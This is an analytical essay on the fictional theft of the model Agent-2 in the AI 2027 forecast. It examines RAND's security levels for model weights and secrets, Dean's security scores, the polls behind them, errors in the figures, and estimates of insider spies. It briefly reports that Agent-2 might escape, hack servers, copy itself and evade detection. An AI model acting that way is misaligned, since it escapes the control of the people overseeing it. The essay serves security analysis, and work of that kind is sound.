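# The theft of Agent-2 in AI 2027: lab security, spies and the race that follows

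## What happens in the theft of Agent-2, and what do the security levels mean?

*AI 2027* is a forecast of the next few years of artificial intelligence, written as a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, from the middle of 2025 until AI systems have taken over AI research. It then splits into two endings, one in which the race goes on and one in which the Americans slow down. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author, and Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean were co-authors. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style. In the chapter for February 2027, Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2, OpenBrain's newest and strongest model. The numbers behind the theft come from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a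 supplement to the scenario that estimates how well OpenBrain would protect its models, how many of its staff would be leaking to China, and how long better protection would take.

AI 2027 is its authors' best guess, and they call it one of many possible futures. They wrote one period at a time, asking what would come next, until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the year in which the theft happens early on, the story depends on AI speeding up its own development, and they allow that progress that year could be about five times faster or slower than they describe.

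In November 2025 the AI 2027 team added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" (the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work) from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, and that at 75 per cent the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. A long sequence of dated events can be the most likely one and still be improbable, so it makes sense to judge the theft on its own rather than by whether the rest of the scenario comes true.

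### From early 2026 to the American response

In early 2026 OpenBrain uses a model called Agent-1 for its own research and makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster than it would without AI. AI 2027 calls this a progress multiplier of 1.5, meaning that one week with AI yields as much as a week and a half without it, even counting the time experiments take to run. The multiplier covers only better methods, which it estimates make up about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power.

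The speed-up makes the model worth stealing. A year earlier, the worst leak OpenBrain had to fear was a research secret. Now, if China stole Agent-1, it could do its own research nearly 50 per cent faster. OpenBrain's security is typical of a fast-growing technology company of about 3,000 people. AI 2027 rates it SL2 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which means it should hold against a lone professional hacker but not against a criminal syndicate or a rogue employee. According to a footnote, about 5 per cent of the staff, or some 150 people, work on security (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The team is highly capable, but management mostly blocks it from adopting any policy that would slow the research.

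By mid-2026 OpenBrain has reached SL3, which should also protect it against the syndicate and the rogue employee. China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary, until now suspicious of software companies, commits the country to the race. He begins to merge its AI companies into one effort led by DeepCent and starts building a giant secure datacenter complex, the Centralized Development Zone, at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese intelligence has been stealing OpenBrain's research secrets for years, and now it plans to steal the weights, the file that contains the model itself. Its hackers think they can get the file with help from their spies, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. The leadership has to decide whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better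 model and risk OpenBrain's security becoming too strong to breach.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project looked back at this chapter and found the six-month gap about right, citing an estimate of seven months, and the 12 per cent share still reasonable. But it saw no sign that Beijing had consolidated its AI companies or heavily prioritised AI computing power, and it concluded that China's awakening, as the chapter describes it, had not yet happened.

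In the story, China waits, and by January 2027 OpenBrain has a better model to steal. Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research, while the latest version of Agent-1 only doubled it. OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, so its training never quite finishes. The safety team finds that the model, if it escaped, might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection, though the tests don't show that it would try to. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for keeping the model in-house, but it mainly wants to use the model for research. About 200 of its researchers and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do, and several of them are Chinese spies.

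In February OpenBrain briefs the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute. The officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is a little worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. Someone raises nationalisation; the President, on the advice of technology executives, decides against it and adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract. They come too late. Beijing orders the theft, and an insider's administrator credentials help the attackers get the file out in under two hours. Early one morning a copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic notices an unusual transfer. The company's leaders tell the White House, and everyone involved can see that a state did it. (Dean's supplement is a little less brisk here: it has the American government finding out within a month.)

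The White House puts military and intelligence personnel on OpenBrain's security team, with orders to prevent another theft. The simplest robust fix would be to close every high-bandwidth connection out of the company's datacenters. OpenBrain closes most of them but keeps the links between the datacenters that train its models, which have to exchange weights quickly, and adds monitoring and another layer of encryption. The President also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. These do no serious immediate damage, because 40 per cent of China's AI computing power is in the Development Zone, cut off from outside networks. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running on its own chips.

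### What a thief gains from weights and from secrets

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the network gives good answers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting data and research. Someone who has the file of weights avoids all of these costs, but still needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they may be able to work out from the file. Running the model is estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

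A copy of the weights works exactly as well as the original. The owner sees nothing missing and cannot recall the copy, monitor its use, or enforce the rules that bind its own customers. The thief can also retrain the model to drop its refusals. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently, citing models from Meta and Mistral.

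Stealing Agent-2 gives DeepCent no extra chips. In the scenario, DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, spread over a larger number of chips of mixed makes and lower average quality. With Agent-2 helping to fix the problems, it takes about a month to get those chips working nearly as efficiently as the American ones. DeepCent also has only the version of Agent-2 that existed at the time of the theft. OpenBrain's version keeps improving every day, while DeepCent's improves only as fast as DeepCent can train it.

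*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic secrets as techniques and design know-how that materially improve an AI system. Its examples range from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to small tricks for tuning a model that a researcher could explain in a few sentences. A company can lock its model weights on a few servers, but its algorithmic secrets are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff. Workshop participants told the RAND team that even a very valuable secret could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

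Dean compares 2 terabytes of weights with 1 kilobyte of secrets a month, and says that stealing the secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth. His figures actually differ by a factor of about two billion, which strengthens his point that limits on how much data can leave a datacenter greatly help protect weights but do almost nothing to protect secrets.

Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen method can improve every later model, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. A spy who had obtained it before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies routinely steal secrets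 from American AI companies but get little out of them, because Russia has no serious AI project that could use them. DeepCent can use such secrets and has been collecting them all along, but it lacks the automated research staff that Agent-2 would provide, which is why the weights are worth one large and risky operation.

### RAND's attackers and the levels that should stop them

RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks by the team, time and money behind them into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each grade has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. The labels in the second column are only typical examples.

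| Grade | Typical attacker | Team | Time | Budget, up to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart these attempts |
| OC2 | Professional hackers on opportunistic jobs | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most of them |
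| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Several months | $1 million | SL3: can likely thwart them |
| OC4 | Standard operations of state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | SL4: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most of them |

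The budgets understate a state's capabilities. RAND points out that intelligence agencies reuse tools and access built up over years, so one more operation costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer. At OC4 and OC5, attackers can also draw on state powers such as legal cover and the interception of communications.

To find out what it would take to stop each grade of attacker, the RAND team interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of the leading AI companies. The team listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, in nine categories, ranging from exploiting unpatched software and stealing passwords, through bribery, extortion and planted job candidates, to armed break-in and military takeover. Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each would be for each grade of attacker against an average technology company with basic defences. Eight of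 the 38 are probably infeasible for anyone below OC4 but feasible for a state. A company that has only ever worried about criminals may have no defence against those eight.

The team used these scores and further rounds of consultation to draw up a benchmark for each level, listing the measures a company at that level would be expected to have. Each list includes the measures from the levels below it. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off laptops. At SL3, authorised staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and the company has a programme against insider threats and two independent layers of security. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted in a protected part of the chip's memory even while the model runs. It also raises the number of layers to four. At SL5, except in production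 use, the weights are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, behind eight layers of security.

No level guarantees security. RAND words its claims more cautiously at the higher levels, saying that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the strongest operations. The report describes its benchmarks as neither a standard nor a compliance regime, and a company that meets every one can still lose its weights through a single gap, such as a forgotten copy on a less secure machine. The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 and much less about the rest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, including states, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and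 capable state.

Dean made the levels more exact for the forecast. In his version, a company has reached weights security level 3, or WSL3, if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping an OC3 attacker who tries to steal its best model's weights in under two months. A second scale, SSL1 to SSL5, covers secrets, and asks whether the company can keep an attacker from getting more than 1 of the 10 most valuable kilobytes of the past month's research. (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also write WSL, but they mean RAND's original levels, which have no 95 per cent threshold.)

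AI 2027 places OpenBrain at SL3, a level that should stop criminals and insiders but, by definition, is not expected to stop a state. If China makes a state-sized attempt while OpenBrain is still at SL3, its success should not be surprising. The security levels don't measure how likely an attack is to succeed, though, and a state can still fail against SL3. In the scenario, Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and gets nothing, because it started late and had not infiltrated the right places.

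So the forecast depends on how hard China tries and whether the leading labs are still at SL3 when it does. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so stealing from a lab at SL3 would not take an exceptional effort, and China could try again if the first attempt went unnoticed. Against a lab at SL4, it would probably need an OC5 operation, and even the most capable states mount only a handful of those.

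## What security level does the forecast give the labs, and how were the numbers reached?

Dean estimates that OpenBrain protects its weights at security level 3.3 in December 2026 and 3.8 in April 2027. China steals Agent-2 between those dates, in February 2027. Dean based the estimates on what AI companies would have reason to do at each date, and checked a few of the later steps against two small polls of security professionals.

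### What WSL and SSL measure

Dean's security levels for model weights add two numbers to the scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues drew up for RAND in 2024. A company at WSL4 has a 95 per cent chance of stopping an OC4 attacker who has two months to get the weights out. RAND gives no such probability, and an OC4 operation may run for a year. A company can work out roughly where it stands on RAND's scale by checking which of the listed measures it has installed, whereas Dean defines a level by how likely the company is to stop the theft. That definition suits a forecast, but nobody outside the company could confirm that it had reached a given level. Telling a 95 per cent success rate from an 80 per cent one would take dozens of OC4 attempts on the same company.

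Because of the two-month limit, much of the question is about bandwidth. To take an 8-terabyte file in two months, a thief has to move 4 terabytes a month, or about 1.5 megabytes a second, continuously. Many home internet connections are faster. If the company can keep unexplained outgoing traffic below that rate, the thief misses the deadline and the company passes, even if the thief has the whole file by the end of the third month, which RAND would still count as theft. The deadline makes sense inside *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain builds a much better model every few months, but less sense for a company that expects its best model to stay valuable for a year. It also makes the security level depend on the size of the file, so the same defences earn a higher level when the model is larger.

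The 95 per cent applies to a single attempt. A company at WSL4 that faced 14 independent OC4 attempts would have about an even chance of losing its weights, because 0.95 to the power of 14 is 0.49. Real attempts aren't independent, since a company that catches one will look harder for the next. Companies at the same level can also differ in how often they stop stronger attackers. A company that stops 90 per cent of OC4 attempts and a company that stops none of them can both be at WSL3. Dean doesn't give a rule for reading a score like 3.3, but presumably it means that the company reliably stops OC3 attackers and has some chance against OC4.

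The secrets levels use the same 95 per cent threshold. A company passes if the attacker gets no more than 1 kilobyte (about 170 words) of the month's most valuable 10 kilobytes of plain text (about 1,700 words).

An attacker could steal the single best kilobyte, about 170 words, every month without ever breaking the level, and a kilobyte can hold a very valuable idea. The one-month window also leaves some thefts uncounted. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights lose their value within weeks while others keep it for years, but Dean's scale would not count a spy's theft of last year's best method.

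Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, in which better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that pace, a month of a lab's secrets would let a rival reach the same result with about 8 per cent less computing power. If AI had tripled the pace, as Agent-2 does in the scenario, the saving would be about 23 per cent.

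### The forecast, date by date

Dean gives each score both as a decimal and rounded down to a whole level. The decimals show changes in the scores more clearly. The file sizes assume one byte per weight, so an 8-terabyte model has about 8 trillion weights.

| Date | Size of weights file | Theft rate given | OpenBrain WSL | DeepCent WSL | OpenBrain SSL | DeepCent SSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
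| Dec 2024 | 1 TB | 0.5 TB a month | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Dec 2025 | 4 TB | 1 TB a month | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Dec 2026 | 8 TB | 2.5 TB a month | 3.3 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Apr 2027 | 10 TB | 5 TB a month | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Aug 2027 | 8 TB | 4 TB a month | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Dec 2027 | 5 TB | 2.5 TB a month | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

The estimates start in December 2024, when the forecast's OpenBrain still stands for real companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Dean assumed that about 1,000 people at such a company worked with the weights in their daily research. WSL3 requires a company to be able to stop a determined employee from stealing the weights, and he did not think a company could do that with so many people having access. So he put these companies at WSL2, and added that an established company like Google might already be at WSL3.

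Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a harsher version of this judgement in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that security at the AI labs was not much better than "random startup security", and that they could barely hold off amateurs. He described thousands of people with access to the most important secrets, almost no background checks, research notes on easily hacked commercial services, and gossip at San Francisco parties. A security expert told him that even if the companies ran a crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. His account is partly first-hand, but it is also advocacy and relies on anecdotes rather than an audit. *AI 2027* links to the essay in its passage on Chinese spies, so the two are not fully independent.

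Aschenbrenner and Dean disagree about Google. He noted that Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had published its own security scale from 0 to 4 and admitted to being at 0. By his reading, a company would need about 1.5 on that scale to stop well-resourced criminals, which is roughly what WSL3 demands. Google may have improved in the months before December 2024, but its own admission makes a WSL3 rating look generous. A report by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy research organisation, gives some later support for a low starting point. Its participants said in January 2026 that many labs still had security closer to that of a university or a startup. Dean's score for the leading company at that time is 2.7.

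He expected little to change in 2025. DeepSeek, the Chinese company, had just released an open-weight model close to the American frontier, and he thought this made secrecy seem less urgent to its American rivals. They also gained more from letting many researchers work with the weights than from restricting access to them. DeepCent's score is close to zero because a company that publishes its models has almost nothing to protect.

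In 2026 the incentives change because OpenBrain's models begin to speed up its research, and a six-month lead is worth more when the leader can use it to get further ahead. The main step to WSL3, in Dean's account, is to restrict the fast internet connections that leave the datacenters. Thieves inside and outside the company both have to get the weights file out through those connections, so the restriction works against either. A straight line between the two December scores crosses level 3 in June 2026, which agrees with the scenario, where OpenBrain reaches SL3 by mid-2026.

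DeepCent climbs much faster in the same year, from 1.2 to 3.4, and overtakes OpenBrain. Dean attributes this to Beijing merging its AI companies in mid-2026 and paying for their protection because it fears American sabotage. The AI Futures Project's own review in August 2026 found no sign of such a merger, so the forecast's reason for the jump no longer holds. This doesn't weaken the theft story, which depends on OpenBrain's defences. It would matter more for the retaliation, because in the scenario American cyberattacks fail against a hardened Chinese site.

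After the theft, OpenBrain moves to WSL4 and the American government steps in. Dean estimates that a top-priority effort would take about 12 months to move either America or China from WSL3 to WSL5, and he doesn't think a private company could do it without government help. He expects China to finish a few months ahead because its computing power is mostly in one place, while America's is spread over many sites.

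OpenBrain's secrets score is lower than its weights score at every date except the last. In 2024 Dean thought that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner, or a well-aimed phishing email, might be enough to get an important secret. An OC2 attacker could afford that bribe, which is consistent with his score of 1.5. He expected no serious change in how the companies ran their offices through 2026. The score improves in 2027, when AI does most of the research and OpenBrain can shut most of its staff out of it. DeepCent barely guards its secrets until it has stolen Agent-2, on the reasoning that a company six months behind has little that the leader would want. It then isolates and watches its staff so strictly that by August its secrets are better protected than OpenBrain's.

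### Who answered the polls, and what the answers can support

The larger poll took place on 16 November 2024 at FAR.Labs, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, California. Of about 30 people present, 27 answered. Twenty-one of them (78 per cent) agreed that a state would most likely steal the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) from an American company before 2030, while four were neutral and two disagreed. Most also doubted that any company would reach SL5 without the government's help.

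The respondents almost certainly came from the AI Security Forum's *AI Security and Global Catastrophic Risk Workshop*, held at FAR.Labs that day. The organisers wanted 20 to 40 people with strong security backgrounds, especially in hardware or in high-stakes fields such as defence, health and finance. They required no knowledge of AI, and the workshop partly aimed to introduce participants to the arguments that powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe. The respondents' opinion is worth having because they knew how intrusions work. But they had chosen to spend a Saturday at an event about AI catastrophe, and may have answered after hours of discussing it. People with the same expertise and no interest in the subject might have agreed less often.

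The 78 per cent is the share of people who thought theft more likely than not, not the probability of a theft. All 21 of them might have put the chance at 55 per cent, or all at 95. The share is uncertain because so few people answered. Even if the 27 had been a random sample of security professionals, the true figure could be anywhere from about 59 to 89 per cent. The statement is also much broader than the event in the scenario. It covers theft by any state from any American company with a frontier model over five years, while *AI 2027* has China take the leading company's best model in February 2027. Even if there were a 78 per cent chance of such a theft by the end of 2029, with the risk spread evenly over the period, the chance of one by the end of February 2027 would be about one in two, and that includes thefts by Russia and thefts from companies other than the leading one.

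Dean ran a smaller poll over Zoom on 23 January 2025. He reports ten people and a 90 per cent response rate, which suggests nine answers, though he refers to ten participants throughout his notes. This time the respondents gave numbers, and he published what appear to be averages without the individual answers. An average of 47 per cent could come from nine people who all see about even odds, or from two groups, one sure the event will happen and the other sure it won't. One person moving from 10 to 90 per cent would shift the average by about nine points.

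Dean explains in three places how he got from a January answer to the forecast. One of the questions refers to Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions, and another to Stargate, a very large American datacenter project.

| Statement | Average answer | What the forecast assumes |
|---|---|---|
| If a state steals frontier weights in 2027, the US government finds out in under a month | 46.9% | It finds out within four weeks |
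| If Washington learns that China stole an AI with a perfect Cybench score, it intervenes urgently to reach SL5 within six months | 32.8% | SL5 takes about 12 months |
| Stargate, or a cluster of similar size, meets SL5 before 2028 | 41.5% | The leading American effort reaches WSL5 around the end of 2027 |

He is open about these changes. He raised the detection figure "slightly" because the scenario has more government involvement than the respondents may have pictured, and he raised the Stargate figure because it has faster AI progress. Both reasons are fair if the forecast is read as a guess at how security would go in a world that already follows *AI 2027*. The lower figures are a better starting point for estimating how secure the labs will actually be at the end of 2027. Dean also had to choose whether the government finds out about the theft, because a story can't leave that at 47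 per cent. After adjusting the probability slightly upward, he chose to have the government find out.

All three answers concern what follows a theft or how soon the strongest protection arrives. Dean published no question about the security level the companies had reached in 2024 or would reach in 2026. The scores that make the February 2027 theft possible (2.2, 2.7, 3.3 and 3.8) therefore rest on his argument about incentives. The polls add at most that a majority of one group of security people thought a theft of this general kind was likely.

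### Errors in the figures

A thief has two months, so the monthly rate in the table should be half the file size, as it is in four of the six rows. For December 2025 Dean gives 1 terabyte a month instead of 2, and for December 2026 he gives 2.5 instead of 4. At those rates the thefts would take four months and a little over three months. The rates would fit files of 1, 2, 5 and 10 terabytes from 2024 to April 2027, which is a plausible series, so perhaps he raised the sizes late and forgot to update the rates. His whole-number table has another leftover, a 2-terabyte file in December 2024 where the decimal table has 1. None of this changes a security level, because he didn't calculate the levels from the rates. A company that used his lower rates as its limit would be stricter than the definition requires.

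His mistake about how much less bandwidth secrets need than weights is harmless too. He also uses the month's best 10 kilobytes of secrets for the security levels but the best 20 to decide which employees count as having access. This makes the link between the levels and the staff numbers less exact, but it hardly matters because he rounds the staff numbers to the nearest hundred or so.

The dates given for WSL4 are mostly consistent. The whole-number table puts OpenBrain at WSL3 in April 2027 and WSL4 in August, while a footnote to the May chapter of *AI 2027* says that OpenBrain already has WSL4. The decimal scores rise from 3.8 to 4.3 over those four months and cross 4 around the end of May or in June. The footnote wrongly equates WSL4 with "3-month SL4", where the supplement says two months. This doesn't change the conclusion, because a company that can hold a thief up for more than three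 months also passes a two-month test. Agent-3 exists from March 2027, so OpenBrain guards it at less than WSL4 for two or three months, just after China has shown that it can get in.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found another mismatch. In the table, DeepCent reaches WSL3 in late 2026, but the scenario implies early 2027, after DeepCent moves its researchers to the secure zone. Dean agreed but left the figures alone because the gap was small. Dean's text also puts DeepCent at SSL2 until after the theft, while the table has it at 0 or 1 until the end of 2026. These mismatches concern the Chinese side's security and don't affect whether China could steal from OpenBrain.

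Two of the dates for the strongest protection are too early by his own account. A 12-month government effort that begins with the theft in February 2027 would end in February 2028, but the table gives December 2027 for WSL5. For secrets, the text puts SSL5 in 2028, after three to six months of further work, but the table again gives December 2027. This weakens any claim that OpenBrain would be safe from China by the end of 2027, but it doesn't affect the forecast for February, when the theft happens.

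The hardest inconsistency to resolve is about OpenBrain's internet connections. In the supplement, OpenBrain reaches WSL3 in 2026 mainly by restricting the fast connections out of its datacenters. In the scenario, it reaches WSL4 in 2027 by closing many of those connections after the theft, which a footnote calls "a relatively quick fix". If OpenBrain had already done most of this work in 2026, the February theft should have been slow, but in the scenario the thieves finish in under two hours. If it hadn't, the main reason for rating it WSL3 no longer holds, and its true level would be closer to WSL2. The account makes most sense if OpenBrain had started restricting its connections but left most of them open. Its security would then be weaker than its rating, which makes the theft easier to believe, and it could have made the same quick fix before the theft.

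For the theft to be plausible, OpenBrain has to be below WSL4 in February 2027. A straight line between the table's December and April figures puts it at about 3.5, so Dean's estimate would have to be nearly half a level too low before the story became hard to believe. The errors described above that bear on OpenBrain's weights suggest, if anything, that his estimate is too high.

### RAND's levels for secrets

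When Dean wrote his forecast, RAND had security levels only for model weights. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published levels for algorithmic secrets, called insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). They cite Dean's forecast as an example of work that tries to quantify the impact of a theft. They decline to do this themselves, and ask what protection an organisation would need to keep a given secret from a given grade of attacker.

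The team consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, and interviewed eight people at more length. They identified 44 ways of stealing secrets, 38 of which come from RAND's earlier list of ways to steal model weights. The six new ones are poisoning training data so that a model leaks secrets, exploiting former employees, drawing information out of people in conversation, watching an organisation from outside, watching it from inside, and reading over someone's shoulder. Most of these new methods require patience and proximity more than technical skill.

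The experts rated how feasible each method would be for each grade of attacker. They thought several were feasible for every attacker, even an amateur with $1,000: exploiting exposed passwords or badly configured systems, tricking employees, using former employees, and tampering with software from outside suppliers. They worried most about human intelligence, meaning spies and the careless talk that spies collect. This method-by-method assessment is good support for Dean's low secrets scores.

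The team then listed the measures a company would need at each level, in addition to RAND's corresponding measures for weights. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. At ISL3, a company needs formal compartments, each with a list of the people allowed in, software that detects unusual behaviour by staff, and a ban on using personal devices for research. ISL4 adds separate encryption for each compartment, limits on foreign travel, and a ban on AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. At ISL5, researchers work only in hardened and isolated buildings, with security clearances, no remote work and possibly living quarters on site.

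OpenBrain's secrets score rises from 2.4 to 3.3 between December 2026 and April 2027. On RAND's list, that would mean going from informal discretion to formal compartments in four months. This doesn't fit the scenario's description of the company in May 2027, when staff still work from a San Francisco office, go to parties and share houses with people from rival AI companies. *AI 2027* describes the office's security as more typical of a technology company than of the military. A company like that might stop a criminal gang from stealing a document, but it would be unlikely to stop 95 out of 100 attempts by a gang with a million dollars to learn 170 valuable words. So 3.3 looks too high, and the later increases look too fast. Dean's forecast goes from 3.3 to 5.0 in eight months, while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the buildings, clearances and supply chains for ISL5 can take years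 to arrange. Dean relies on superhuman AI to do the monitoring and on a much smaller staff, and RAND's experts considered neither.

They and Dean also differ on how much damage one spy can do. Dean thinks a single spy or coerced person among 200 researchers would make SSL5 "almost impossible". This follows from his definitions, which count people as having access only if they can see more than a tenth of the month's best material, while SSL5 allows only about a tenth to leak. RAND's approach is to make people with that much access rare. If a company split its secrets among 20 compartments and let nobody work in more than one, a spy would steal about a twentieth of them, and the company could still meet Dean's standard for SSL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect compartments at ISL4 to limit the damage in this way when a state has placed an agent on the staff.

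Aschenbrenner was also hopeful on this point. He guessed that only dozens of people at a lab truly need the key details of a given breakthrough, and noted that quantitative trading firms keep secrets that someone could give away in an hour's conversation. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so strict separation would slow their work. Their experts disagreed about whether the protection would justify the slower research. OpenBrain is in a race and would feel the slowdown every day, so it will probably leave many people with broad access for as long as it needs human researchers. Any spies among them could do the damage that Dean describes.

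## How many compromised insiders would a lab have?

Dean estimates that a lab would have 20 compromised employees in December 2026. He defines these as privileged-access employees who are actively leaking to the other side, either as spies or under coercion. Privileged-access employees have authorised access to more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes of sensitive text from the past 30 days. A tenth is about 340 words, so a researcher who knows one or two of the month's best ideas in detail would probably qualify. This excludes an engineer whose password a hacker has stolen, and the office cleaner in Dean's example of a $5,000 bribe, who has no authorised access to anything.

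| Date | OpenBrain: privileged | OpenBrain: compromised | Share | DeepCent: privileged | DeepCent: compromised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Dec 2025 | 1,500 | 10 | 0.7% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Dec 2026 | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% | 400 | 3 | 0.8% |
| Apr 2027 | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 300 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Aug 2027 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Dec 2027 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100 | 0 | 0% |

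OpenBrain hires through 2026, then cuts its privileged group from 2,000 to 300 in four months by firing some people and shutting others out of the most sensitive work. Dean expects the compromised share to rise until the end of 2026, as intelligence services take more interest in AI. After that he expects it to stay roughly constant, as tighter lab security offsets the services' greater recruiting efforts. His figures for OpenBrain don't quite match this, since the share halves by August and reaches zero by December, but in a group of 100 or 200 the difference is one person.

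The Chinese figures are odder, though the theft of Agent-2 doesn't depend on them. Dean writes that he set DeepCent's rate slightly below OpenBrain's, but for the end of 2025 he gives it ten compromised people out of 1,000, a higher share than OpenBrain's ten out of 1,500. He also thinks a company six months behind has little the leader would want, which makes ten American informants at DeepCent hard to explain.

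### The Manhattan Project comparison

Dean writes that his starting rate of 0.5 per cent is "roughly consistent" with the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War. That rate would mean about five spies among the 1,000, but he gives no names and no source.

Five compromised insiders is an easy number to reach if rank doesn't matter. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified Oscar Seborer as the fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory where the atomic bomb was built, along with Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass. A fifth spy, George Koval, worked for Soviet military intelligence at nuclear laboratories in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Dayton, Ohio, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Historians suspect a few others on the wider Manhattan Project.

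But most of these spies were not important people. Fuchs was a physicist and would be on any list of the top 1,000. Hall was a junior scientist, the youngest physicist at Los Alamos. Greenglass was a machinist, according to a news report reposted by RallyPoint. Seborer was studying electrical engineering when he joined the Army, which put him in a training programme for recruits with an academic background, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. A strict count gives one or two spies in the top 1,000, or 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. A count that includes all five should also include the machinists and soldiers who weren't spies, and the project employed far more than 1,000 people. The 0.5 per cent figure seems to divide the spies in the whole project by only the top 1,000 staff.

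Two things push the estimate back up. First, Dean's definition depends on access, and a junior physicist can have plenty of it. Hall gave the Soviets information about the plutonium bomb. Second, there may be spies whom nobody has found. Klehr and Haynes point out that until 1995 the public knew of only two spies at Los Alamos, Fuchs and Greenglass. Decoded Soviet cables released that year added Hall, and Seborer's name came out only in 2019.

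The motives were different too. The Soviet Union was an American ally during the war. Hall approached Soviet intelligence himself, and Seborer came from a family with connections to it. China may find fewer volunteers of that kind in San Francisco, though it can put pressure on the relatives of some staff, an option the Soviet Union hardly had with a machinist from New York. The comparison makes a rate of a few per thousand believable, but it doesn't distinguish 0.5 per cent from 0.1 per cent or support the rise to 1 per cent.

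### From one person to a group

Even a small chance that any one person is a spy becomes a large chance that a big group contains one. If each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of being a spy, the chance that a group of 200 contains none is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37 per cent. That leaves a 63 per cent chance of at least one spy. At 1 per cent per person, the chance is 87 per cent.

Respondents to Dean's January 2025 poll also estimated the chance that 200 top AI researchers in an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, "even if selected to avoid this". The average was 51 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for a Chinese project. These figures imply rates of about 0.36 per cent and 0.19 per cent per person. Dean describes the American project as having a 60 per cent higher chance of infiltration, which is right for the group, but the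 implied risk per person is nearly twice that of the Chinese project.

| Chance per person | Basis | At least one among 100 | Among 200 | Among 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Strict Manhattan Project count | 10% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.36% | Poll, American project | 30% | 51% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | Dean's rate for 2024 | 39% | 63% | over 99% |
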